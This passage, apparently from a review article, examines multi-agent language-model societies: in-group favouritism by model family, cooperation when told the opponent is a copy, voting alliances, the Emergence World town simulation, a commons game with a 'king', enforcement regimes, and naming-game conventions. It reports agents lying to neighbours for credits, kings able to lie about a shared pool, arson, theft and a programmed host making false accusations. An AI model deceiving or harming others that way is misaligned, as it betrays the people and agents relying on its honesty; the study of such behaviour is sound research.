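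Camps also led to wrong answers. In a third task, the group elected a representative whose answer to a graduate-level science question became the group's answer. Labels lowered the success rate from 82% to 75% with nine agents and from 72% to 64% with twelve. In one labelled run, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, on the grounds that "Qwen models are usually reliable". In the next round, two Qwen agents sent the first agent the wrong answer, and it switched to that answer. The group then elected the agent that the first had voted for and got the question wrong.

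In the two games without a right answer, the candidates differ only in their numbers and messages, so similar judgement has little chance to affect the votes. Copies of the same model might well vote together without labels if the candidates had different policies. The science task gave the agents something to judge, and unlabelled groups still formed no camps, but the graph recorded which representative each agent voted for, not its answer. The Leader Election prompt also told agents that the leader would speak for the group to humans, which may have encouraged them to consider whom they wanted to represent them.

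### When taking sides has a price

An agent in these games could favour its own label without giving anything up. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested what happens when favouring others means giving something up. Eight agents built on one model belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. It then made a series of separate test decisions. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the insider minus those given to the outsider.

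When agents had to give away all ten points, labels alone, with no shared history, produced a median favouritism of about 6 points among the 12 OpenAI models that showed a clear effect. When agents could keep points for themselves, this fell to about 2. Much of the effect of labels alone therefore depends on agents losing nothing by being generous. This suggests that the camps in Del Giudice and colleagues' games might also weaken if agents had to give something up to take sides, though nobody has yet run the games that way.

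When there was a price, what agents had seen affected favouritism more than the label did. Ten rounds of history added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Chen also replaced the real histories with scripted ones. When the script showed everyone sharing equally, favouritism was close to zero. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, agents on all 15 models favoured the other group too. When it showed a stingy insider and a generous outsider, the 11 stronger models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider.

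Chen concludes that these agents conform to the behaviour they observe and have no fixed loyalty to their group. This conformity could also strengthen the camps in mixed groups. In labelled Leader Election with twelve agents, about 60% of messages named a model family, so an agent would soon see others taking sides by family and might copy them. Comparing first-round votes with later ones would show how much of the split exists before agents have anything to copy.

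Some recent models show no bias towards a bare label. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the points almost evenly with or without a price. Del Giudice and colleagues used fairly small open models, so their result may not extend to the strongest ones. But the split may not stay even in a divided society. When Chen showed Astra a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, its favouritism rose to 5.6 points.

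The size of these effects also depends on the prompt's wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect persisted on nine stronger models under every wording.

Chen's groups were arbitrary, so they don't show how agents treat others on their own model when something is at stake. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tested this in a simulated market where agents emailed each other and a model classified each email as misaligned or not. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.12 times as high when sender and receiver came from the same provider, but the margin of error ran from 0.74 to 1.68, so there was no clear difference. When a GPT model classified the emails, the odds were 1.71 times as high and the margin excluded 1, which would mean that agents treated their own provider's agents worse.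 Because the result depended on which model classified the emails, the question remains open.

### Models told that they face themselves

Telling a model that the other player is a copy can change how much it cooperates, but the direction depends on the rest of the prompt. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used 20 rounds of the public goods game described earlier. Both players receive 10 points each round, and whatever they put into the pot grows by 60%. A player who contributes C points, when the total is T, ends the round with

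(10 − C) + 1.6T ÷ 2

Each point contributed returns only 0.8 to the contributor, so keeping the point earns more if the other player's choice is fixed. But if the other player is a copy that matches every contribution, each point returns 1.6, so even a model that maximizes only its own score does better by contributing.

GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The prompt called the other player either "another AI agent" or, falsely, by the model's own name. It also told each model to put collective welfare first, to put its own payoff first, or neither. These are the changes in average contribution when models believed they were facing themselves and both players had the same instruction:

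| Instruction | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Neutral | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Selfish | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |

When the two players had different instructions, Llama 4 was erratic, but the pattern mostly held for the other three models. The increase under the selfish instruction fits the reasoning about copies. The decrease under the collective instruction is harder to explain. Long and Teplica suggest the models may have been wary that a player as capable as themselves would defect.

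Neither change proved stable in a second experiment, in which the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning and no longer repeated the opponent's name each round. No average difference was larger than 1.3 points. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 now mostly gave less when told they faced themselves, including in several pairings where they had the selfish instruction.

The third experiment used four real copies of one model. Under the collective instruction, when told about the copies, Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more, Llama 4 gave up to 1.5 points more, and Qwen3 gave more in the first five rounds. This is the opposite of the first experiment's result. Under the selfish instruction, Qwen3 gave up to 2.5 points more when told about the copies, Llama 4 gave less, and Sonnet 4 showed no clear change. GPT-4o showed no clear change under any instruction.

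The design also makes it hard to attribute the differences to self-recognition. Models were never told the name of a different model, so any name might have had the same effect. The prompts also differed in other ways, such as whether the instruction about welfare or payoff came before or after the description of the opponent. Such details could matter, because prompt layout strongly affected cooperation in Ye and colleagues' tests.

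### Groups with copies and groups without

Agents in an ordinary debate aren't told which models are present, so any alliances can only be seen in their votes. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) had agents write laws for four difficult cases about AI. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, possibly its own. A winning proposal earned 10 points. Some groups had five copies of a single model, and others had ten agents, each on a different model.

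Agents changed their vote between consecutive rounds 43% of the time in same-model groups and 72% in mixed groups. They voted for an agent that had just voted for them 45% of the time in same-model groups and 16% in mixed groups. Hota and Jokinen conclude that sharing a model makes alliances tighter.

Group size accounts for part of the difference. Agents voting at random would change their vote 80% of the time in a group of five and 90% in a group of ten, and would return any particular vote 20% and 10% of the time, respectively. The gaps that remain after allowing for this are smaller but still substantial. Group size also fully explains the reported difference in the share of possible voting links that agents used. That share was 0.25 among five copies and 0.11 among ten different models, which is what one vote per agent produces (1/4 and 1/9).

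Steady votes also don't necessarily mean alliances. If each of five agents always votes for its own proposal, their votes never change, but they haven't formed a coalition. Copies of Llama 2 voted for their own proposals 87% of the time and copies of Qwen3 did so 74% of the time, while no model exceeded 44% in the mixed groups.

Hota and Jokinen warn that their same-model sessions merely duplicate one model, so they report only descriptive figures for these sessions and run statistical tests only on the mixed groups. This caution is especially important because they ran each model on each case only once.

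The experiment can't show whether agents prefer others built on their own model, because no agent had to choose between a possible ally on the same model and one on a different model. All of an agent's possible allies shared its model in the same-model groups, and none did in the mixed groups. A group split 5:5 between two models would give agents that choice.

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested mixed groups with two agents each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. The agents sorted themselves into teams to answer questions. A division into teams counts as stable if no agent would rather switch teams. With a prompt designed for this task, mixed groups reached a stable division in 73% of episodes, compared with 81% for all-Claude groups, 79% for all-GPT-4 groups and 62% for all-Llama groups. Mixed groups answered more accurately, scoring 0.81 against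 0.68 to 0.76 for the single-model groups.

These figures call for caution, because the models date from 2024 and the ability scores shown to the agents are the researchers' own estimates. The formula for a team's value adds up its members' best abilities and subtracts a penalty for coordination. With the published numbers, every agent would get at least 0.51 alone and less than 0.20 in any pair, so all six should stay alone, yet the reported teams averaged 2.1 members. The researchers tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to switch, so it may measure how consistent their answers were more than how good their choices were. Guo and colleagues don't report how often agents teamed up with others built on the same model.

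### What a one-model simulation cannot show

Agents that all run on the same model may still split into factions, but those factions can't form along model lines. The homophily ratio can't be calculated for such a society, because it compares pairs within a model family with pairs across families, and every pair here is within one family. The absence of model-based factions is therefore no evidence of how the same agents would behave if a second model joined.

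Copies of one model can still divide along other lines, such as assigned labels or opposing instructions. A researcher could tell half of them that they are Qwen agents and half that they are Gemma agents. The camps in Del Giudice and colleagues' study followed false labels, so this simple test might reproduce much of what happens when agents built on different models see one another's model names. But it would miss any camps caused by similar judgement or style, because all the agents share both.

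Agents may also favour others because they are labelled as AIs. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models showed their strongest in-group favouritism towards a consensus of fellow AIs. If agents in a one-model society know that the others are AIs, they may therefore follow the majority more readily. With no humans in the group for comparison, a researcher could mistake this for independent agreement.

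## What changes when a simulated society runs on several models instead of one?

The experiments so far mostly gave agents a narrow task, such as setting a price or electing a leader. In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI let agents live in a simulated town for 15 days. Four versions of the town each ran all their agents on a different model, and a fifth used a mixture of the four. The choice of model greatly affected what happened in the town. It is much less certain whether mixing the models also changed how each one behaved.

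### One town, five populations

Every version of the town has ten residents with the same names and jobs. A resident's energy falls constantly, and the resident dies if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each resident starts with three credits and earns more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on grants. Residents can also give credits away or steal them.

Any resident can propose a law at the town hall. A proposal passes if 70% of residents support it, counting the proposer, and the system then carries it out, even if that means deleting a resident. Residents can also punch one another, steal and set fire to buildings. The prompt and the tool descriptions label these acts as crimes, but they carry no penalty.

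Each one-model town ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The mixed town had two Claude, two GPT, three Grok and three Gemini agents.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes in favour | Gini | Verified lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 98% | 0.48 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 55% to 85% | 0.51 | 5 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | few votes | none | 4 |
| GPT | 0 | 2 | no votes | none | 0 |
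| Mixed | 3 | 352 | near 55% | 0.59 | 12 |

The crime counts come from an account that Akkil and colleagues published on the company's website, and the other figures from their paper.

The Gemini town had 683 crimes and the Grok town had 183, but the Grok town lasted only about four days, and both had about 4.6 crimes per resident per day. Crime alone doesn't explain the deaths, because everyone in the Gemini town survived and everyone in the Grok town died. The GPT town's residents also all died within a week, although the town had almost no crime.

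The deaths seem to have more to do with neglected upkeep. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, studied the released logs to rebuild the town and concluded that residents died from lack of energy. Some still had credits when they died but had stopped recharging. Arson may have contributed, since residents recharge at home and a burning building stays closed for four hours. But survival in this town mostly depends on whether a model keeps up a routine, so it is a poor measure of how well its agents get along.

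### Three survivors

Only three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. If each had fared as its model did alone, the two Claude and three Gemini agents would have survived and the other five would have died. The survivors probably included both Claude agents, since both signed a letter welcoming a new resident whom the survivors hoped to create. If so, at least two of the three Gemini agents died, although all ten agents in the Gemini-only town survived.

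One of the Gemini agents, Mira, was voted out rather than starving. The company says Mira cast the deciding vote after its relationships and the town's government had broken down. Survival in the mixed town therefore wasn't a simple blend of the one-model results. But this is one run, and one of the deaths depended on a single vote.

The small number of survivors also makes the inequality figures hard to compare. The Gini coefficient covers only survivors, so the mixed town's 0.59 is based on three agents. With the usual formula, the highest possible value for n agents is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.90 for ten agents but only 0.67 for three. A Gini of 0.59 means that one of the three held about 90% of their combined credits. This is extreme inequality, much closer to the maximum than Claude's 0.48 or Gemini's 0.51. The figure doesn't measure how wealth was distributed while all ten were alive,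 or whether the richest survivor had power over the others.

Agents in the mixed town also voluntarily transferred more credits to one another: 4.4 per agent per day, compared with 1.4 in the Gemini town and 0.8 in the Claude town. Frequent gifts and payments can still leave a society very unequal.

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) provide better evidence on models and inequality. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, they put 100 agents to work in a simulated Nepali tourist district. They ran the same economy nine times each on Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-20b, with matched starting conditions. On gpt-oss, the Gini coefficient was 5.8% higher (about 0.71, compared with 0.67 on Qwen), and the median agent was 23% poorer. The difference went the same way in all nine pairs (p = 0.004, the lowest value possible in this test with nine pairs). Removing the agents' memory had no detectable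 effect on either measure, in a comparison of only six pairs.

The model therefore affects inequality, but not necessarily by making agents greedier or more generous. Attempts to use economic tools failed about twice as often on gpt-oss, and an agent whose transactions fail may end up poorer however greedy or generous it is. The length of the run matters too. In the one run that lasted 26 weeks, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.67 to 0.64, almost as large a change as the one from switching models. Regmi and colleagues never mixed the two models in one town, so their results don't show how a mix of models affects inequality.

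### Why the mixed town disagreed more

The prompt in Emergence World told every agent to think critically about proposals and not to vote for everything. The Claude agents still voted yes 98% of the time. In the mixed town, approval was close to 55%, and Akkil and colleagues describe anything below that level as gridlock. If the proposer votes yes and each of the other nine agents independently has a 55% chance of voting yes, only about 36% of proposals pass.

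The mixed town added 15 articles to its constitution, more than the Gemini town (12) but fewer than the Claude town (32). So its agents disagreed more than those in the Claude town, but they still passed laws.

Claude's 98% may also overstate how much its agents agreed. A proposal passed automatically once six residents besides the proposer had voted for it, and the Claude agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal. So about three residents never voted on a typical proposal, and they may have been more sceptical than those who did or just as enthusiastic.

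The disagreement in the mixed town shows that the town's rules don't produce unanimity by themselves. But residents write their own proposals, so the two towns voted on different ones, and comparing them can't establish that the Claude agents were voting out of habit. The released voting records allow a more direct test, though Akkil and colleagues don't separately report the votes of the two Claude agents in the mixed town. If those two also approved nearly everything while the others rejected half of it, that would suggest the model is disposed to approve proposals.

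### Who broke the rules?

For the mixed town, the paper breaks violations down by agent. The rates below are violations as a share of all actions:

| Model | Agents in mixed town | Violations | Rate in mixed town | Rate in its own town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok | 3 | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT | 2 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude | 2 | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

Two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations. The third, Anchor, committed three, so agents on the same model in the same town behaved very differently.

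If each model's agents had committed violations at the same rate as in their own town, the mixed town would have had about 385. The actual total was lower, and Grok accounts for nearly two thirds of the difference. Its agents committed 10 violations, compared with about 105 at their usual rate.

Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's behaviour shifts towards the norms of the agents around it. On their account, a mostly law-abiding population restrained Grok, while exposure to violence made Claude slightly worse. But they describe that population inconsistently, attributing Grok's improvement to a "low-violation majority" and later saying that the Claude agents lived among a "high-violation majority". Eight of the ten agents committed only 21 violations between them, so "low-violation majority" fits better.

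The violent pair may also have been a coalition. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026) reports that two Gemini agents formed an alliance, took power and burned down public institutions before they fell out. Akkil and colleagues describe a different kind of partnership between the two Claude agents, in which one wrote a blog post that built on four earlier papers from the town, including one by the other. Both partnerships were between agents on the same model, although only 8 of the 45 possible pairs in the town share one. But observers picked these two out because they made good stories, and nobody has counted the alliances between agents on different models. If sharing a model did bring these pairs together, visible labels are an unlikely reason, because each agent's prompt named its own model but the list of other residents gave only their names, locations and approximate credits.

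### 352 crimes or 237?

The company's account reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown lists 237. Neither document explains the difference. A stricter definition of crime in the paper is unlikely to be the reason, because its 237 crimes include at least one act of intimidation, which its definition excludes.

The paper also gives two different counts of Flora's arson. The breakdown lists 28 fires, and a later passage gives 56, twice as many. Akkil and colleagues may have counted the same logs in more than one way, but this is a guess. A third figure, 600, comes from a language model that classified every logged action. It should be higher, because besides crimes the model counted lies, failed attempts and times when an agent only wrote about a crime.

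The gap matters more for the town's total than for the comparison between models. The paper's rates for the mixed and one-model towns presumably come from the same method, and Flora and Mira would be far ahead on any of these counts. But it would be a mistake to combine the total of 352 with the paper's breakdown and conclude that two agents committed 216 of 352 crimes.

The company's account also says that crime in the mixed town levelled off when seven agents died. The paper suggests this might reflect growing restraint. A simpler explanation is that most of the residents, including Mira, were dead and could no longer commit crimes.

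### Did Claude turn coercive?

The company wrote that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when they shared a society with agents running on other models. Huxiu made the stronger claim that the agents had learned these tactics to survive.

One Claude agent, Kade, committed all of the Claude agents' violations in a single episode. By the tenth day, Flora had twice burned down the home of Kade, who was the town's risk researcher. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice, and these were its only violations in 4,122 actions. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed none in about 4,000.

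Kade retaliated against an arsonist but didn't burn anything or attack bystanders, which is different from adopting the arsonist's norms. The all-Claude town had no arsonist, so we don't know how a Claude agent there would have responded to one. Adding a scripted arsonist to an otherwise all-Claude town would test this. If Claude agents retaliate there too, the provocation, rather than the presence of other models, explains Kade's behaviour.

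The numbers are also too small to establish a change. Kade took 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town without a violation. If its underlying violation rate had been the same in both towns, and violations were independent, the chance of seeing none would still have been about one in four. The real chance was probably higher, because the three violations in the mixed town all happened in one dispute.

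### Lies that the crime count misses

The Claude town was the safest in terms of violence, as the title of Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, suggests, but it also had the most verified lies. In a typical case, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would soon shut down, and asked each of them for a credit, while the town's ledger showed that it still had credits to spend.

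Akkil and colleagues found these cases by having Gemini 2.5 Flash flag suspicious actions and then checking each flag against the records. In the mixed town, only 12 of the 28 flags were confirmed lies, and several others were true complaints about theft or arson. The 18 confirmed cases in the Claude town exclude 11 false claims that agents spread as part of openly declared experiments on how the town would respond.

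As with crime, the total number of lies depends on how long a town lasted. Claude's ten agents told 18 lies over 15 days, or 0.12 per agent per day. Grok's agents told four over about four days, or roughly 0.10 per agent per day. Gemini's rate was about 0.03, though a judge from the Gemini family may have missed some of its lies.

The mix of models appears to affect lying, though the paper doesn't discuss this. Claude agents told 18 lies in the Claude-only town, but none of the 12 confirmed lies in the mixed town. Ten Gemini agents told five lies in the Gemini-only town, while three told ten in the mixed town. If Kade's three offences are evidence that living with other models made Claude worse, these figures are equally good evidence that it made Claude more honest.

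Neither conclusion is safe, because a lie told to five neighbours counts as five flags, and all 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes. Two Claude agents could easily have avoided such an episode by chance. Begging may also work better in a town full of Claude agents, who may be more willing to help.

### Neighbours or jobs?

Grok's tenfold fall in offending is the strongest evidence for normative drift. Neither chance variation between individual actions nor the agents' early deaths can explain it. In Grok's own town the fighting began within hours, so even agents that died early had plenty of time to offend.

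The models' different jobs might explain some of it. Akkil and colleagues gave each model in the mixed town a fixed set of jobs, whereas Roytburg and Ippolito rotated them. Gemini's three agents were Anchor, Flora and Mira. Anchor's job description calls for "physical confrontations", Flora's recommends destabilising rivals, and Mira's involves manipulating other agents in social experiments. Claude got the risk researcher and the community anchor, whom the prompt describes as the city's conscience.

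Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town, ran it entirely on a newer Grok model, and found that an agent's job can strongly affect how many crimes it commits. In one of their studies, the agent with the Anchor job committed 827 of the 917 crimes. The other nine agents averaged ten each, about a ninth of the average for the whole town. Taking the Anchor job away from Grok, as the mixed town did, could therefore produce a fall in crime of roughly the reported size, even if the neighbours had no influence.

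Two facts suggest that jobs don't fully explain the violence. When Gemini had the Anchor job, it committed only three violations, so the job doesn't produce violence on every model. Violence was also more widespread in the original all-Grok town. Kade, whose job doesn't call for fighting, had a violation rate of 3.6% there, not far below the town's average of 4.6%. The released logs should allow a comparison between the three jobs Grok had in the mixed town and the same three in the all-Grok town, which would help separate the effect of jobs from that of neighbours.

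If the neighbours did reduce violence, they may have done so by limiting the chances for retaliation rather than by passing on norms of restraint. Much of the violence in the Grok town consisted of chains of retaliation. In one, Blackbox punched Anchor, Anchor punched back, and within about an hour Flora was threatening and robbing Anchor. Such a chain needs at least two agents that are inclined to hit back. With only three Grok agents among ten, there were fewer chances for these chains to start.

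The larger problem is that each town's figures come from one run. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and say the overall pattern was consistent but the numbers varied. In the rebuilt town, five runs with the same rules and model had between 2 and 123 crimes. Variation that large wouldn't obscure the contrast between a Claude town and a Grok town, but it could easily obscure a difference as small as the one between Gemini's 5.3% and 4.2%.

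Akkil and colleagues also tested only one mixture of models, so we don't know whether a town with nine Claude agents and one Gemini agent would stay peaceful or whether one agent setting fires would be enough to ruin it. Most of the models were cheaper versions, and at least one is no longer available. The researchers therefore present their results as examples of what researchers can learn from such a town, and make no causal claims about the models.

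### When the rules put one agent in charge

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested what happens when one agent starts with more power than the others, which no agent does in Emergence World. Four agents running on the same model share a pool of $120. In each of 12 rounds they take money from it, and whatever remains doubles, up to a limit of $120. The pool collapses if less than $12 is left.

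Each of the four agents earns a third of every dollar it takes from the pool and a quarter of every dollar left in it. Taking a dollar therefore gains an agent about 8 cents in that round and costs each of the others 25 cents. The pool can survive indefinitely if the four together take no more than half of it.

In the equal version, everyone chooses at once and can take up to $30. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool to the others and can lie about it. The table shows the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, out of five runs each:

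| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five of these six models look equally cooperative when players have equal power, but they behave differently when power is unequal. A researcher who used only GPT-4o might conclude that AI societies can survive under a king, but with GPT-5 every such society collapsed, usually within about four rounds. In the first round, GPT-4o's kings took $17.40 on average, while GPT-4o-mini's took $72.60. Human kings took $18.16 in the laboratory experiment on which Borah based the game.

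Power also increased inequality far more on GPT-4o-mini than on GPT-4o. Among equals, agents earned almost the same as one another on both models. With a king, the Gini coefficient of earnings rose to 0.35 on GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 on GPT-4o. The king's advantage comes from the rules, whereas price leadership developed from the sellers' own pricing habits. Both models behaved much as before when Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels, so the advantage doesn't depend on the word "king".

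Borah found that pools collapsed sooner on models whose leaders took more, and concluded that the most powerful agent largely decides a society's fate. This is hard to establish with one model, because a greedy king always rules subjects with the same dispositions. Societies on GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini both collapsed after about one round under a king, but for different reasons. GPT-4o-mini's subjects never took more than a sustainable share, while its kings always did. On o4-mini, the subjects always exceeded their share, and so did most of the kings. Putting a GPT-4o king over o4-mini subjects, and the reverse, would show whether the king's or the subjects' behaviour matters more. Borah lists mixed societies among the things still to test.

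### What enforcement changes

Nothing in Emergence World punished crime, so its results describe how models behave when laws are unenforced. Hyland-Wood and colleagues added enforcement to their rebuilt town. They have an interest in the outcome because they designed the record-keeping system they were testing, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

One study compared four regimes, with five runs of each. Committing crimes was advantageous in this version of the simulation because the researchers had raised the rewards for it.

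| Regime | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Punishment, with uncertain proof | 267 | 18 |
| Punishment, with certain proof | 260 | 9 |
| Software refuses every crime | 0 | 0 |

The zero follows from the design, since residents can't commit a crime that the software won't carry out. Blocking crimes this way removes differences in violence between models, whatever their dispositions, but it doesn't prevent lies in ordinary speech or ensure that residents survive. In an earlier study, residents refused all crime in three towns, and one of those towns still collapsed because its residents ran out of energy.

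Punishment had no visible effect on Anchor. In a follow-up study that let residents report crimes from anywhere, Anchor received 54 of the 57 punishments, and punished agents typically committed another crime after one hour of game time. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more of the conflict its job description demanded.

The other nine agents committed fewer crimes under both punishment regimes. Actual punishments can hardly explain this, because there were only 17 proven reports across the five runs of one regime and 11 across the five runs of the other. The prompts described how enforcement worked, and that may have been enough to deter the agents. With only five runs per regime and large variation between runs, the difference could also be chance.

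An organisation that controls enforcement can use it to dominate the others. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the residents among three organisations and let one of them, the host, run the town's guard and records. When they programmed the host to cheat, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, upheld all 55 of its false accusations against innocent residents, and rejected all 42 genuine complaints. The victims kept filing complaints and retaliated no more than under an honest host, and nobody proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents. When every action instead needed the other organisations' approval, the same cheating achieved nothing.

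All three organisations ran on Grok, so this passivity may be a trait of that model. Other models may not respond the same way, since one of the two Claude agents in the mixed town eventually hit back at an arsonist, though the other never did.

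## How does one convention or opinion come to dominate a population?

A norm can dominate a society without anyone enforcing it. People in many countries shake hands when they meet, though bowing would work as well, because each person expects the others to do it. The simulated towns are too complicated for researchers to trace how one norm prevails over another, so most of the evidence comes from a much simpler experiment, the naming game.

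### The naming game

In the classic naming game, one agent says a name for an object to another. If the listener has that name on its list, both agents drop every other name. Otherwise the listener adds it. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes three stages. Agents first collect competing names, then their lists gradually grow alike, and finally the population quickly settles on one name. If no agent prefers any name, the winning name is random.

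Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, adapted the game for language models. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a name at the same time, usually a single letter. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt lists the agent's last five encounters, with both players' choices and the points earned. It doesn't mention a wider population, so agents have no reason to seek agreement beyond their current partner.

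The researchers ran the game on Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in populations of 24 agents that all used the same model. The agents had ten letters to choose from, and populations on every model came to agree on a single letter without direction. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

### How an even choice tips

In a simpler version with only two names, Q and M, Ashery and colleagues measured how a Llama 3.1 agent responds to different histories:

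| Encounters so far (own choice, partner's choice) | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Q, M | 95% |
| M, Q | under 1% |
| Q, M, then M, Q | 55% |
| M, Q, then Q, M | 85% |
| Q, Q, then Q, M | 94% |
| M, M, then M, Q | 16% |

A new agent has no measurable preference between the two names. After one encounter, it nearly always keeps its name if it matched its partner's and switches to its partner's name if it didn't. Agents apply this rule almost equally to both names, and they still choose M about half the time.

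The preference for M appears in the third encounter. An agent that has failed twice, playing each name once, chooses M 55% of the time if it played Q first and 85% if it played M first. These histories are the same with the names swapped, so the two figures would add up to 100% if the agent treated the names equally, but they add up to 140%.

Agents now choose M 56% of the time, averaged over the eight most likely histories. When two agents meet, they match on M in about 32% of encounters and on Q in about 19%. Agents repeat what worked, so M enters more memories and later agents become more likely to choose it. All 40 populations settled on M.

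Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. It comes from how the model, and therefore every agent, reacts to particular histories, so testing single agents with empty memories would miss it.

The evidence for a collective bias is stronger for some models than for others. Llama 3 populations also chose M in all 40 runs, and Llama 2 populations did so in 36, but Claude populations split 26 to 14. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so Claude may have had no collective bias between these two names.

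Critics objected that the models might be reproducing a game from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that this objection overlooks the collective bias. Knowing the game could help agents agree, but it wouldn't explain why they favour one of two arbitrary names. The bias also appeared when the names were random six-character strings, which the models are unlikely to have seen in any account of the game.

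### How many agents does it take to overturn a convention?

Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one name and added agents that always played the other. They call these agents a committed minority. The raw counts come from the preprint of *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*:

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
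|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

With the three Llama models, the name that populations usually choose is also harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. Claude populations needed five committed agents to overturn either name, which fits Claude's weak preference between the two. In an experiment with people, the threshold was about 25% of the group.

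The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters instead of five, and each of their figures comes from three runs. For the other models, the researchers counted a takeover only if it happened within 30 rounds, each with as many encounters as there were agents, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

Committed agents gain influence by never responding to anyone. They don't persuade or bargain, and a few lines of ordinary software could do the same thing. By contrast, Altera's three anti-tax campaigners, who made up 11% of their Minecraft society, had to argue for their position and win a change in the law.

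### Why group size matters

Running a language model for every choice takes a lot of compute in large groups. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) reduced the compute by using a table of the model's choice probabilities. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can be in only 1,365 states. For each state, they recorded the model's probability of choosing each word, and then simulated agents that drew their choices from this table. The results closely matched those from running the models directly.

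They tested eleven pairs of socially loaded words on Qwen QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Interaction changed the models' initial preferences in three ways:

- It amplified some. Populations that initially leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" settled on "Mexican" more often than the lean alone would suggest.
- It created others. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" tended to settle on "African".
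- It reversed a few. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay".

The direction also depends on the model. When the options were "her" and "his", single agents on all four models behaved almost identically, but populations of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his".

The outcome is more predictable in larger groups. With the words "White" and "African", GPT-4o populations that reached agreement chose "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. The size at which the outcome becomes certain ranges from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

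Luck explains much of how one convention comes to dominate. If ten agents choose between two words at random, one word gets at least seven of the ten choices about a third of the time, and that early lead can decide the outcome. Among 1,000 agents, a split that uneven practically never happens by chance, which gives small but consistent tendencies in the model time to take effect.

When a model does not favour any one convention, chance decides which one dominates, even if every agent runs on that model. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), 24 copies of GPT-4o converged on one of three labels although they had no initial favourite and no reward for agreeing. A norm can therefore dominate a one-model population without the model favouring it. Repeating the run helps to show whether the model favours that norm.

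### An infinitely large population

To explain why large populations become predictable, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field method. It imagines a population so large that luck averages out, and tracks the share of agents in each memory state instead of following individual agents. If xₖ is the share with memory k, it changes over time as

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

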